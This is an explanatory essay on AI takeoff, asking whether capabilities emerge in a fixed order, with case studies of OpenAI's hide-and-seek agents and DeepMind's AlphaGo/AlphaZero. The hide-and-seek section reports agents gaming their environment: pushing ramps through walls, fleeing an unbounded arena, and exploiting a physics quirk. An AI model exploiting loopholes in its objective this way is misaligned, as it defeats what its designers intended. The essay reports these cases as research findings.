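# Do AI capabilities arrive in a fixed order? Narrow systems, general systems and the timing of takeoff

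## The claimed pattern and its terms

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which AI progress speeds up sharply. Researchers disagree about when a takeoff might begin, how long it would last and what would start it. In one family of accounts, AI systems gain capabilities one at a time in a set order, with gaps between them, and takeoff begins once they reach a particular capability, usually the ability to improve AI or to plan over long periods. Some game-playing programs did learn in roughly this way. It is much less clear that large language models do, or that knowing the order would help anyone predict when a takeoff will begin.

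The claimed pattern resembles the speed of a car that spends twenty minutes in town traffic, then joins a motorway and doubles its speed within seconds. How sharp the change has to be depends partly on the definition. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a fairly gradual takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate on the subject, he thinks world output will double over a full four years before it first doubles in one year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so even the gradual version would be very fast by ordinary standards.

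A *narrow system* is an AI built or trained for one domain, such as the route planner in a phone. A *general system* handles many unrelated kinds of task, such as a chatbot that can draft a complaint to a landlord, translate a menu and repair a spreadsheet formula. *Emergence* is the moment when performance on a task first passes a stated threshold. A learner driver improves gradually but passes the driving test on a particular day, and that day would have come later with a stricter examiner. A *pause* is the time between the arrival of one capability and the next, like the months between the theory test and the road test. AI developers can pause deliberately, just as a learner can put off the road test.

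### Three claims in one

The staircase picture combines three claims:

1. Capabilities arrive one at a time, with pauses between them.
2. The order is the same from one system to another.
3. The pauses set the date of takeoff.

No one writer states all three claims. They come from different writers arguing about different things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

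Infant development shows that skills can arrive in a common order even if some steps are unnecessary and the timing is hard to predict. The *WHO Motor Development Study* followed 816 children in five countries through six milestones, including sitting without support, crawling and walking. About 90% of the children reached five of the milestones in a common sequence, but 4.3% never crawled on hands and knees. The age ranges for the milestones also overlapped, and walking had one of the widest, so a parent who knows the sequence still can't predict the month in which a child will walk.

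Several AI capabilities might arrive together. At the extreme, general intelligence might arrive in one step, as some writers infer from human evolution. Or each system might learn step by step but in its own order. Developers may also be able to change the order. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) similarly argues that investors, by backing some technologies over others, could change the order in which AI transforms different parts of society.

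Besides a shared order, the claim about dates depends on whether developers must finish each capability before starting the next. If they must, the times between capabilities add up, and a delay anywhere moves the date of takeoff. If they can work on all of them at once, the date depends only on whichever arrives last, and a delay to any of the others may not change it. Forecasts that add up the time between milestones, such as the *AI 2027* scenario, depend heavily on which description is right.

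### Good's machine designer and Yudkowsky's cascades

The idea that one capability matters above the rest goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

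In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into steps, from human-level AI to AI smarter than any human, and then to AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. The argument assumes, as Chalmers acknowledges, that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems. It also contains less of a fixed sequence than later writers found in it. Good's machine is better than people at everything at once, so its definition implies no order in which skills arrive. The idea that machine design is the skill that matters survived, though a machine could have that skill and still be very bad at law or plumbing.

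The idea of a *cascade*, in which one advance makes a different advance possible, comes from *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and debt records to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, and with them people who could spend their whole lives on one subject. Each invention brought the next within reach, so steady effort produced what looks from a distance like a jump.

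A *cycle* is more regular, because the output of a process goes back in as its input. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number that do so per split is called *k*. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006. Over 10,000 rounds, that would multiply a burst of neutrons about four hundred times, while a *k* of 0.9994, only 0.0012 lower, would cut it to about a four-hundredth of its size.

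Cascades have an order because each step depends on an earlier, different one, whereas a cycle repeats the same step and has a threshold instead. Yudkowsky connected the two by predicting that AI's growth would jump when AI became able to do AI theory itself, turning a cascade of separate advances into a cycle. He did not expect this cycle to run as smoothly as a uranium pile, because a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He offered no timetable and thought it very difficult to predict which developments would cascade. Even if a cascade happened once in human history, another might not follow the same order.

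### What "self-improvement" can mean

Writers use "self-improvement" for at least three different things.

The mildest form is AI that speeds up human researchers by writing code, running experiments or searching the literature. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak improvement loops of this sort as arguably already at work. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that saving effort at one stage of research does not necessarily shorten the whole development cycle. For example, a team that writes its code in half the time may still wait just as long for a model to train.

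AI that does all the research is a much stronger idea. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, describes it as a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved, and estimates at least a 60% chance that this happens by the end of 2028.

Then there is a loop that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration: AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power for training stay fixed. Their basic model tracks algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as a given level of ability takes less computing power to reach; AI capability, *C*; and the pace of new algorithmic improvements, written *Ȧ*. It links them by elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The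 loop accelerates if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The term on the left represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. The product represents the effect through AI, where better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds improvements faster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.5% and raises AI capability by 0.8%, and that each 1% of capability adds another 0.5% to the pace of discovery. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the growth rate falls over time. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that each 1% of capability adds 0.75%, the sum is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.1 and growth accelerates.

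Full automation does not guarantee that the sum exceeds 1. A laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if good ideas ran out quickly enough, so Cunningham and colleagues think Good's explosion may not follow from his premises. Their rough estimate for September 2026 is that acceleration would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI ability, to increase research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual increase since the launch of coding agents at about 9% per point, though it had been rising.

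Acceleration does not require full automation either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number much like Fermi's *k*. It is the boost that an AI improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the gains compound from one generation of AI to the next. This can happen with people involved throughout, so long as they check and use the AI's contributions efficiently. Progress can also be very rapid while the number is below 1, if the speed comes from spending more. However high the number is, the time needed to develop each successor limits how fast the gains can compound.

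Burtsev's threshold fits awkwardly into the staircase because it need not fall at any particular level of model ability. It also depends on the researchers, the computers and the difficulty of the remaining problems, so two companies with identical models could be on opposite sides of it. An AI can be tested on how well it helps or replaces researchers, but an accelerating loop happens to an industry, so listing it as another skill can cause confusion.

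### Planning a task and choosing a research programme

*Planning* means working out a sequence of steps towards a goal, before or while acting. A coding agent plans when it reads a bug report, lists the files to change and tests each change in turn. It works over minutes or hours, towards a goal that someone else supplied. Choosing a research programme is a different sort of problem, because it means deciding which goals deserve months of work and expensive experiments, and when to abandon them.

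*Research taste* is the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a relevant experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind human-written papers that were not yet public, and the humans who had worked on those questions graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to start over. The experiment did not test whether they could choose the research questions themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also separates choosing which research directions deserve checking from the later problem of checking whether they have worked.

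An *overhang* is ability that builds up unused until a missing capability arrives. If research taste comes last, the overhang may be large. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* argues that AI's own research ideas contribute little while its taste is worse than that of humans and computing power limits experiments, but may suddenly contribute a great deal once its taste surpasses that of the best people. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares the missing capability to the gears of a machine and gives copying a human brain in software as the likely example. A project that was 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities.

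Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Companies have every reason to use a mediocre skill as soon as it is profitable, so large overhangs should be rare. On that view, the date when self-improvement arrives depends on how much skill counts as arrival. Any attempt to compare the order of skills in two systems has the same problem.

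### Measuring whether two orders agree

*Rank correlation* is a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how closely two orderings agree. Identical orders score 1, exactly opposite orders score -1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. Take two imaginary systems that each learn five skills:

| Skill | Place in system A | Place in system B | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
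| Changing to capitals | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Translating words | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding numbers | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking an argument | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. The usual formula, Spearman's, multiplies that sum by 6, divides by *n*(*n*² − 1), where *n* is the number of skills, and subtracts the result from 1. Here that gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

With only five skills, a score of 0.8 is weaker evidence than it looks. Five skills can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those orders would agree with system A's at least this well, so a random order has about a one in fifteen chance of doing so. The same score on a longer list of skills would be much harder to explain by luck.

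A high score can also hide an important difference. Suppose system B learns everything in system A's order, except that checking an argument moves up from fifth place to third. The correlation is still 0.7, even though the skill that a takeoff might depend on now arrives before two others. The formula also leaves out time. The result would be the same if system A learned its five skills in a week and system B took ten years. Rank correlation can therefore test whether systems share an order, but not whether the pauses between skills determine when a takeoff happens.

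A capability's place in the table depends on the threshold for emergence. Suppose that at five successive checks a system translates words with 20, 55, 65, 72 and 82% accuracy, and adds numbers with 5, 10, 40, 85 and 95%. With the threshold at 50%, translation emerges at the second check and addition at the fourth. With the threshold at 80%, addition still emerges at the fourth check but translation emerges at the fifth, so the order reverses even though the system is the same.

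The problem appears in real data. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the order in which language models acquired simple skills. The average rank correlation was 0.81 when they used a fixed accuracy as the threshold, but it dropped substantially when they used a fraction of each model's own best score. They reasonably explain that a weak model that never gets beyond 20% on a task reaches four-fifths of its best at 16%, which hardly counts as having learned it. Fixed thresholds are probably better for that reason, but someone still has to choose the level. Forecasters of takeoff usually care about the level of the best human researchers, and an order that holds for simple word and number tasks may not hold at that level.

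## Hide-and-seek: six strategies learned in order

The clearest example of a narrow system gaining abilities in sequence comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek, which OpenAI had software agents play nearly 500 million times. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) reports that the agents went through six strategies, each a response to the one before. The last two surprised the researchers.

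Each game took place in a physics simulator, in a square arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Each team had one to three agents, and a game lasted 240 moves. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the seekers could not move for the first 96 moves, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could push objects around and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

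Once the seekers were free to move, the hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost a point whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the reverse. OpenAI explained that agents earned nothing for touching a box, building a wall or exploring the arena.

The agents knew nothing about the game at the start. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and earns a reward for good results, and by self-play, in which its opponents are copies of itself. As the hiders improved, the seekers faced a harder task, and vice versa. Chess and Go programs have also used self-play.

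### The strategies and the pauses between them

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them to make a shelter. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to use their preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

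Then no new strategy appeared for about 270 million games, until the seekers learned to push a box up to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers called this "box surfing". Finally, the hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

| Strategy | Team | Games played when it appeared | Pause before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | Early in training | None |
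| Building shelters | Hiders | 25 million | 25 million from the start |
| Climbing in by ramp | Seekers | 100 million | 75 million |
| Locking the ramps away | Hiders | 110 million | 10 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million | 270 million |
| Locking the boxes | Hiders | 458 million | 78 million |

These numbers are approximate. The game count for the last strategy comes from Quanta Magazine, which reports that box surfing appeared after almost 390 million games. Using that figure, the last two pauses would be about 280 million and 70 million games. Either way, the longest pause was more than 25 times as long as the shortest.

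### Why the strategies came in this order

Most of the strategies helped only against opponents that had already learned the previous one, so the agents had little reason to learn them in a different order. Seekers had little use for a ramp until there was a shelter to climb into, and hiders who dragged ramps away before seekers started climbing them would only have wasted preparation time. Researchers call this an *autocurriculum*, in which competing agents set each other a series of new problems and no teacher has to choose them.

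The sequence resembles one of Yudkowsky's cascades, but each strategy created a stronger need for the next. Farming made writing possible, but a farming society could have gone without it, whereas a seeker facing a locked shelter had to find a way in or keep losing.

OpenAI also trained agents without competition, giving them the same kinds of objects but rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely met before. These agents did not develop the sequence of strategies seen in hide-and-seek. OpenAI described them as moving objects around with no apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents did recognisable things such as building shelters.

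The rules determined the problems the agents faced more than the solutions they found. Some hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early version of the arena, which had no boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. They always won, so neither side had anything more to learn until the researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it.

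Box surfing also depended on a quirk of the simulator. An agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so if it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved with it. With more realistic physics, the fifth and sixth strategies would presumably never have appeared.

### Changing the arena and the scale of training

The published results average three training runs with different random starting points. That is a small sample, but more runs would probably have produced a similar order, because the game determines so much of it.

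Variety in the arena mattered more. In the full version, features such as the layout and the number of agents changed from game to game, and all six strategies emerged. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variety, the agents got through only four stages, or two. Some hiders learned cruder tricks instead, such as running around with a box as a shield. In a simpler arena with one fixed room, the details differed but the problems came in the same order. Hiders blocked the doorways with boxes, seekers used a ramp to get over the walls, and hiders then learned to take the ramp into the room.

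OpenAI also varied the batch size, the amount of play the system learns from at each update. Larger batches greatly reduced the time needed to reach the fourth strategy, locking the ramps away, but above a certain size they made little difference to the number of games needed. With the two smallest batches, the agents never reached that strategy in the games allowed, so a developer who had tried only those settings might have concluded that there were fewer strategies to learn than there are.

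The strategies appeared in the same order in these experiments, although the later ones often did not appear. But the experiments were not very good at detecting a different order, because they measured how far the agents got along a sequence the researchers already knew. A rank correlation between two runs would have a similar weakness. Agents can't learn to defend against ramps before anyone uses ramps, so the correlation would be high almost by definition.

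### Trying to predict the next strategy

Baker and colleagues originally thought that locking the ramps away would be the last strategy. Someone checking this at 110 million games would have had only the earlier waits to go on, which were 25 million, 75 million and 10 million games, or about 37 million on average. By 185 million games, the current wait would have equalled the longest of these and training would have looked finished, but box surfing emerged 195 million games later.

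The scores alone would not have shown whether the teams were still improving, because one team's gain is the other's loss. A steady score can mean that both teams are improving or that both are stuck.

New attacks may take longer to learn than the defences against them. After the first shelters, the seekers took 75 million and 270 million games to learn their two new attacks, while the hiders took 10 million and 78 million to learn their defences. The hiders already knew how to lock boxes, so for each defence they mostly used an old skill in a new place. Box surfing required several actions in a row that were useless until the last one worked. These two facts might explain the difference, but two attacks and two defences are too few to base a forecast on.

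Baker told Inverse that the whole run took less than five days, which works out to roughly 100 million games a day. At that rate, the shortest pause lasted about two and a half hours and the longest a little under three days.

Faster computers would shorten both. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game to run at over 1.9 million steps a second on a single graphics processor. At 240 steps a game, simulating the 270 million games before box surfing would take about nine and a half hours, plus the time needed to train the agents. They were measuring the simulator's speed and did not set out to repeat the six stages, but their figure shows how much the calendar length of a pause can change when the game stays the same.

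Baker and colleagues think the agents are unlikely to go beyond six strategies without changes to the arena. They may well be right, since there are only so many things to do with a few boxes and ramps, though they had also expected the sequence to end at four.

### What a general system lacks

Hide-and-seek had a single reward, a closed world and an opponent that adapted. Large language models mostly learn under other conditions.

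Large language models learn from more than a single narrow score. In the usual process, as Dharna and colleagues describe it, a model first learns from vast amounts of internet data, and reinforcement learning then teaches it particular skills such as mathematics and coding. A model can improve at French and at Python during the same week of training, because it doesn't have to learn one before it has a reason to learn the other. Some skills may still depend on others, as long division depends on subtraction, but that order comes from the subject matter.

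A language model also has to deal with a far more open world than the hide-and-seek agents did, because developers can give it new tools and new kinds of task. The agents had the same few types of object throughout. When OpenAI tested them on other tasks, it found that they could not readily reuse the shelter-building skill they had learned in the game. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them the ability to solve problems they have never met. Forecasts of takeoff usually concern that general ability, whereas the six strategies are evidence about how agents adapt to a niche.

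The missing opponent is probably the biggest difference for the order of skills. Text on the internet does not become harder to predict as a model gets better at predicting it. But general systems can be given opponents. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), a general model writes programs for rival sides, such as a pursuer and an evader, and tries to make each better at beating the other. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) discusses hide-and-seek alongside a similar project called Digital Red Queen, in which language models write small programs that fight for survival inside a simulated computer. Each new program must compete against all the earlier winners. Contests like these could well produce a sequence of tactics, but that sequence would be specific to the contest and would not show whether the underlying model will learn law before biology.

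In October 2026, the MirroS laboratory made a more direct comparison by testing general agents on a version of hide-and-seek. In *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider prepared the scene and then one seeker searched it. The agents acted by writing short programs. After every round of five games, they reviewed their mistakes and added lessons to a written playbook for the next round. The hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within about 20 games), and the seekers were using ramps by round 10 (within about 50 games).

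So the first two uses of tools came in the same order as in 2019, as one would expect when ramps are mainly useful for getting over barriers. The pause between them shrank from 75 million games to about 30. MirroS warns against treating this as a direct measure of learning efficiency, because its agents already knew about objects and tools from their earlier training, while OpenAI's started from nothing. The new agents mostly had to learn how to carry out the moves. For example, one seeker jumped from its ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

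## Chess and Go: fast progress in one domain

Self-play had produced better-known results in board games before OpenAI tried it on hide-and-seek. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of game-playing programs. The first beat a professional Go player, and the last beat the world's strongest programs at Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, after only hours of training. Some writers took this speed as a sign that general AI could also advance very quickly, but the training followed decades of slower work on game programs, and each trained network could play only one game.

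### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. No computer can search all the possible positions, so AlphaGo narrowed the search with one neural network that suggested promising moves and another that estimated who was winning. The early versions learned from expert human games before playing against themselves. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo became the first AI system to beat a Go professional in October 2015, when it defeated the European champion, Fan Hui. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles.

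AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random moves and playing only against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, which DeepMind had trained for several months. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and called the result AlphaZero.

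| Program | Date | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Human games, then self-play | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Human games, then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Human games, then self-play | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Self-play for 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | October 2017 | Self-play for 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
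| AlphaZero, chess | December 2017 | Self-play; passed the Stockfish program after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | December 2017 | Self-play; passed the Elmo program in under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | December 2017 | Self-play; passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

The training times are short partly because DeepMind used so many computers. It ran 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games they produced in the four hours before AlphaZero passed Stockfish.

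AlphaZero's training method was fairly general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and each copy was narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

### A better player with the same learning method

AlphaGo Zero trained in a loop. In each position, the network gave every legal move a probability and estimated the chance of winning. The program then explored 1,600 continuations, which usually led it to a better move than the network's first guess. After the game, the training algorithm adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves the search had favoured, and its estimates closer to the result. The improved network made the next search stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say each round slightly improved the player and the quality of the games it learned from.

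This is a cycle in Yudkowsky's sense. It improved the player's moves, but the learning algorithm, which DeepMind's researchers wrote, stayed the same from the first game to the last. The researchers did tune the search settings automatically, but in a separate process between training runs.

People also made the design improvements. When Silver and colleagues switched AlphaGo's networks to a newer type, its rating rose by more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Combining its two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaZero never proposed a change of this kind to its own design, so it doesn't fit any of the usual meanings of "self-improvement" in AI research.

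AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the long wait that preceded box surfing in hide-and-seek. One likely reason is that slightly better moves in Go win slightly more games, whereas half-learned box surfing won none. Particular skills can still change suddenly while the overall rating rises smoothly.

### Decades for chess, and for most of Go

Progress was much slower when measured over the history of research. AI Impacts (2020), a project that studies past AI progress, estimates that chess programs took around 50 years to go from beginner level to superhuman, and that Go programs took more than 30. Image classifiers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

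Chess programs advanced through the human range at a fairly steady pace. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a human beginner at an Elo rating of about 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. On the rating lists collected in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program for a personal computer was rated 1631 in 1984, about the level of a decent club player, and such programs passed the best humans by 2005. IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware, had beaten the world champion in 1997.

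Progress in Go looks fast mainly because the last stage was fast. Programs reached beginner level by 1987 but stayed below professional level for nearly three decades. AlphaGo then went from its first win over a professional to 60 straight wins over the best players in 15 months. In DeepMind's later tournament between the versions, AlphaGo Lee was about 600 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Fan, and AlphaGo Master was another 1,100 points stronger.

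Go programs therefore took 15 months to cross "the human range" if the range starts with professionals, or 30 years if it starts with beginners. A forecaster who had seen only the years when programs played at amateur level would have had little reason to expect the sudden change.

AlphaZero's four hours measure the length of one training run using a method that people had already invented. A takeoff forecast must also include the time it takes to invent the next method.

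### What AlphaZero learned about chess

AlphaZero trained without human chess games, so it is a good test of whether the game itself determines the order in which chess is learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside the network at many points during training (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

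The network passes each position through 20 layers of calculation, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers. The researchers took 100,000 positions from human games and scored each one for an idea such as king safety, using Stockfish's formulas or their own. They then looked for a weighted sum of the network's numbers, which they call a *probe*, that would reproduce those scores, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. If such a simple sum predicts the scores well, the network's calculations contain the idea in a form that is easy to read out. The researchers fitted a new probe for each layer and each stage of training, so they could see when an idea appeared.

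A probe can find an idea that the network never uses, so the researchers also checked how well the same ideas predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning, and how much weight each one carried.

AlphaZero first learned about *material*, the total value of the pieces on each side. It learned most of what it would learn about material between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, out of a million. King safety, threats and *mobility* (how freely the pieces can move) carried substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. AlphaZero picked up the standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000 steps and spent hundreds of thousands more refining them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), the shorter version of the study, calls this "a natural sequence".

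The order makes sense because a player who doesn't know that a queen is worth more than a pawn can't tell whether an attack on the queen matters. Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first.

Still, the sequence has few clear stages. Many ideas became readable at about the same time, around 32,000 steps, or 3% of the way through training. AlphaZero adopted one standard first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, within only 10,000 steps. It learned about material early, then gained a large group of skills almost together, and a very long period of refinement followed. This partly supports a common order, but not the idea that capabilities arrive one at a time with pauses between them.

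The position of one idea in the order also depends on how the researchers defined its arrival. The 2021 version of the study describes *space*, roughly the area of the board that a side controls, as emerging late, with a fairly low weight. In the 2022 version, the researchers averaged three training runs and looked for the first weight that differed reliably from zero. By that measure, space arrives at 2,000 steps, tied for first with material.

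Kramnik's judgement fits the broad sequence. Before he saw the other results, he studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero. The version at 32,000 training steps won all 100 of its games against the version at 16,000, which he thought had only a crude grasp of material. He attributed the next improvement mainly to king safety, and the one after that to a better sense of which attacks would succeed.

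He also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as forcing the win of a piece, before it learned slower positional play. To check, McGrath and colleagues had successive versions of AlphaZero play from ten tactical openings and ten quieter ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical games and 343 in the quieter ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 in the tactical games and 123 in the quieter ones.

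The researchers treat this as circumstantial evidence, and it is rather weak. If tactics came first, positional play should have been catching up by the later stage, but tactics still improved more. The quieter openings also led to more draws, which make the stronger player's Elo lead look smaller.

### Different runs and human history

A second training run produced a very similar pattern of chess ideas. This gives some support to the claim of a shared order, though both runs used the same algorithm and settings. The researchers expect that changing how often the practice games used the newest network would change when openings appear, and they did not study weaker settings.

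The runs agreed less about particular openings. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the most important openings in chess, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good. Of four AlphaZero runs that differed only in their random start, two gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, and two gave nearly as much to the other.

Human experts long thought the Berlin defence was slightly worse than the other reply, until Kramnik championed it at the top level, whereas the AlphaZero runs that favoured it settled on it early in training.

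The researchers compared the two histories using *entropy*, a measure of how widely choices are spread. If a player chooses move *i* with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and 2<sup>*H*</sup> is the number of equally likely moves that would give the same spread. White has 20 possible first moves. AlphaZero began with an entropy of 4.32 bits, equivalent to an even choice among all 20, and ended with 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven. In human games recorded between 1400 and 1800 the figure is 0.33 bits, little more than one move, because nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, or nearly four moves.

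AlphaZero started with every move and discarded the bad ones, while human players started with one good move and slowly added others. The comparison is imperfect because the database has only 135 games from before 1800, mostly by fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner.

Go provides a clearer exception to the order in which humans learn. A *ladder* is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, sometimes right across the board. It is among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered it only late in training, after much subtler ideas. At 3 hours it was greedily capturing stones, much as a human beginner does, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence. A person can follow a ladder by repeating one simple rule, but linking stones so far apart may have been hard for the network.

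These findings all concern ideas that people already have names for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found patterns in AlphaZero's chess that are absent from human games, and turned some of them into lessons for four leading grandmasters. The earlier study used a list of human concepts, which leaves out such patterns, so it doesn't show where they belong in the order.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

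A few days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that it supported his side of his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI project could race far ahead of the rest of the world. ("Foom" is their word for a very sudden takeoff.)

As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's position, AI should not progress this fast, because it would need a large stock of human knowledge about each domain and specialised parts from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero learned without centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger than earlier versions. Its design was also simpler, and a single laboratory built it. In about two years, computer Go went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human. Yudkowsky had expected such speed from AI that improves itself, but here it came from people improving and simplifying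 a design.

He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he argued that if general AI had to develop slowly and depend on many suppliers, progress in Go should have followed the same pattern.

Hanson replied that he had never doubted that AI could make quick progress in a narrow domain. Computer science has produced many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list, and he considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition. He doubted that one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. In his view, people usually solve broad problems with complicated combinations of tools, and most of the gains come from many small improvements made by many teams. He therefore saw AlphaGo Zero as little evidence that the last missing tool would let its owner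 pull ahead.

He compared a Go program to one firm's product and a general AI to a nation's economy. A single invention can transform a product but rarely a nation. He thought that at past rates of progress, human-level AI across the whole economy might be centuries away. He would take the evidence more seriously if broad AI systems turned out to be simple.

AlphaZero's chess win over Stockfish was less clear evidence for the power of simple designs than Yudkowsky's supporters might have hoped. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post roughly estimated that AlphaZero had 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish in the match. The same extra power might have strengthened Stockfish by about 240 Elo points, more than AlphaZero's winning margin. Because the estimate treats very different kinds of computation as equal, it is a reason to treat the evidence cautiously but not to dismiss it, and AlphaZero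 did learn chess without human help.

### What general systems have shown since

Later large language models are the kind of evidence Hanson asked for, and they support Yudkowsky on simplicity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, made this connection in a comment on the same post. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early models, used a simple, standard design, the transformer, and a great deal of computing power. They competed with more specialised programs without further training for each task, and larger models performed substantially better. Hanson's estimate of "centuries" now looks far too long.

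AlphaGo Zero succeeded without human games, but language models learned from a vast stock of human text. Another commenter had argued in 2017 that a general AI would have to learn most facts from what people had said and written. A Go player can work everything out from the board and the rules, but someone who has never been to China knows about it only through other people. The simple design of language models turned out to be a very efficient way of absorbing this accumulated knowledge, which Yudkowsky had called "crap".

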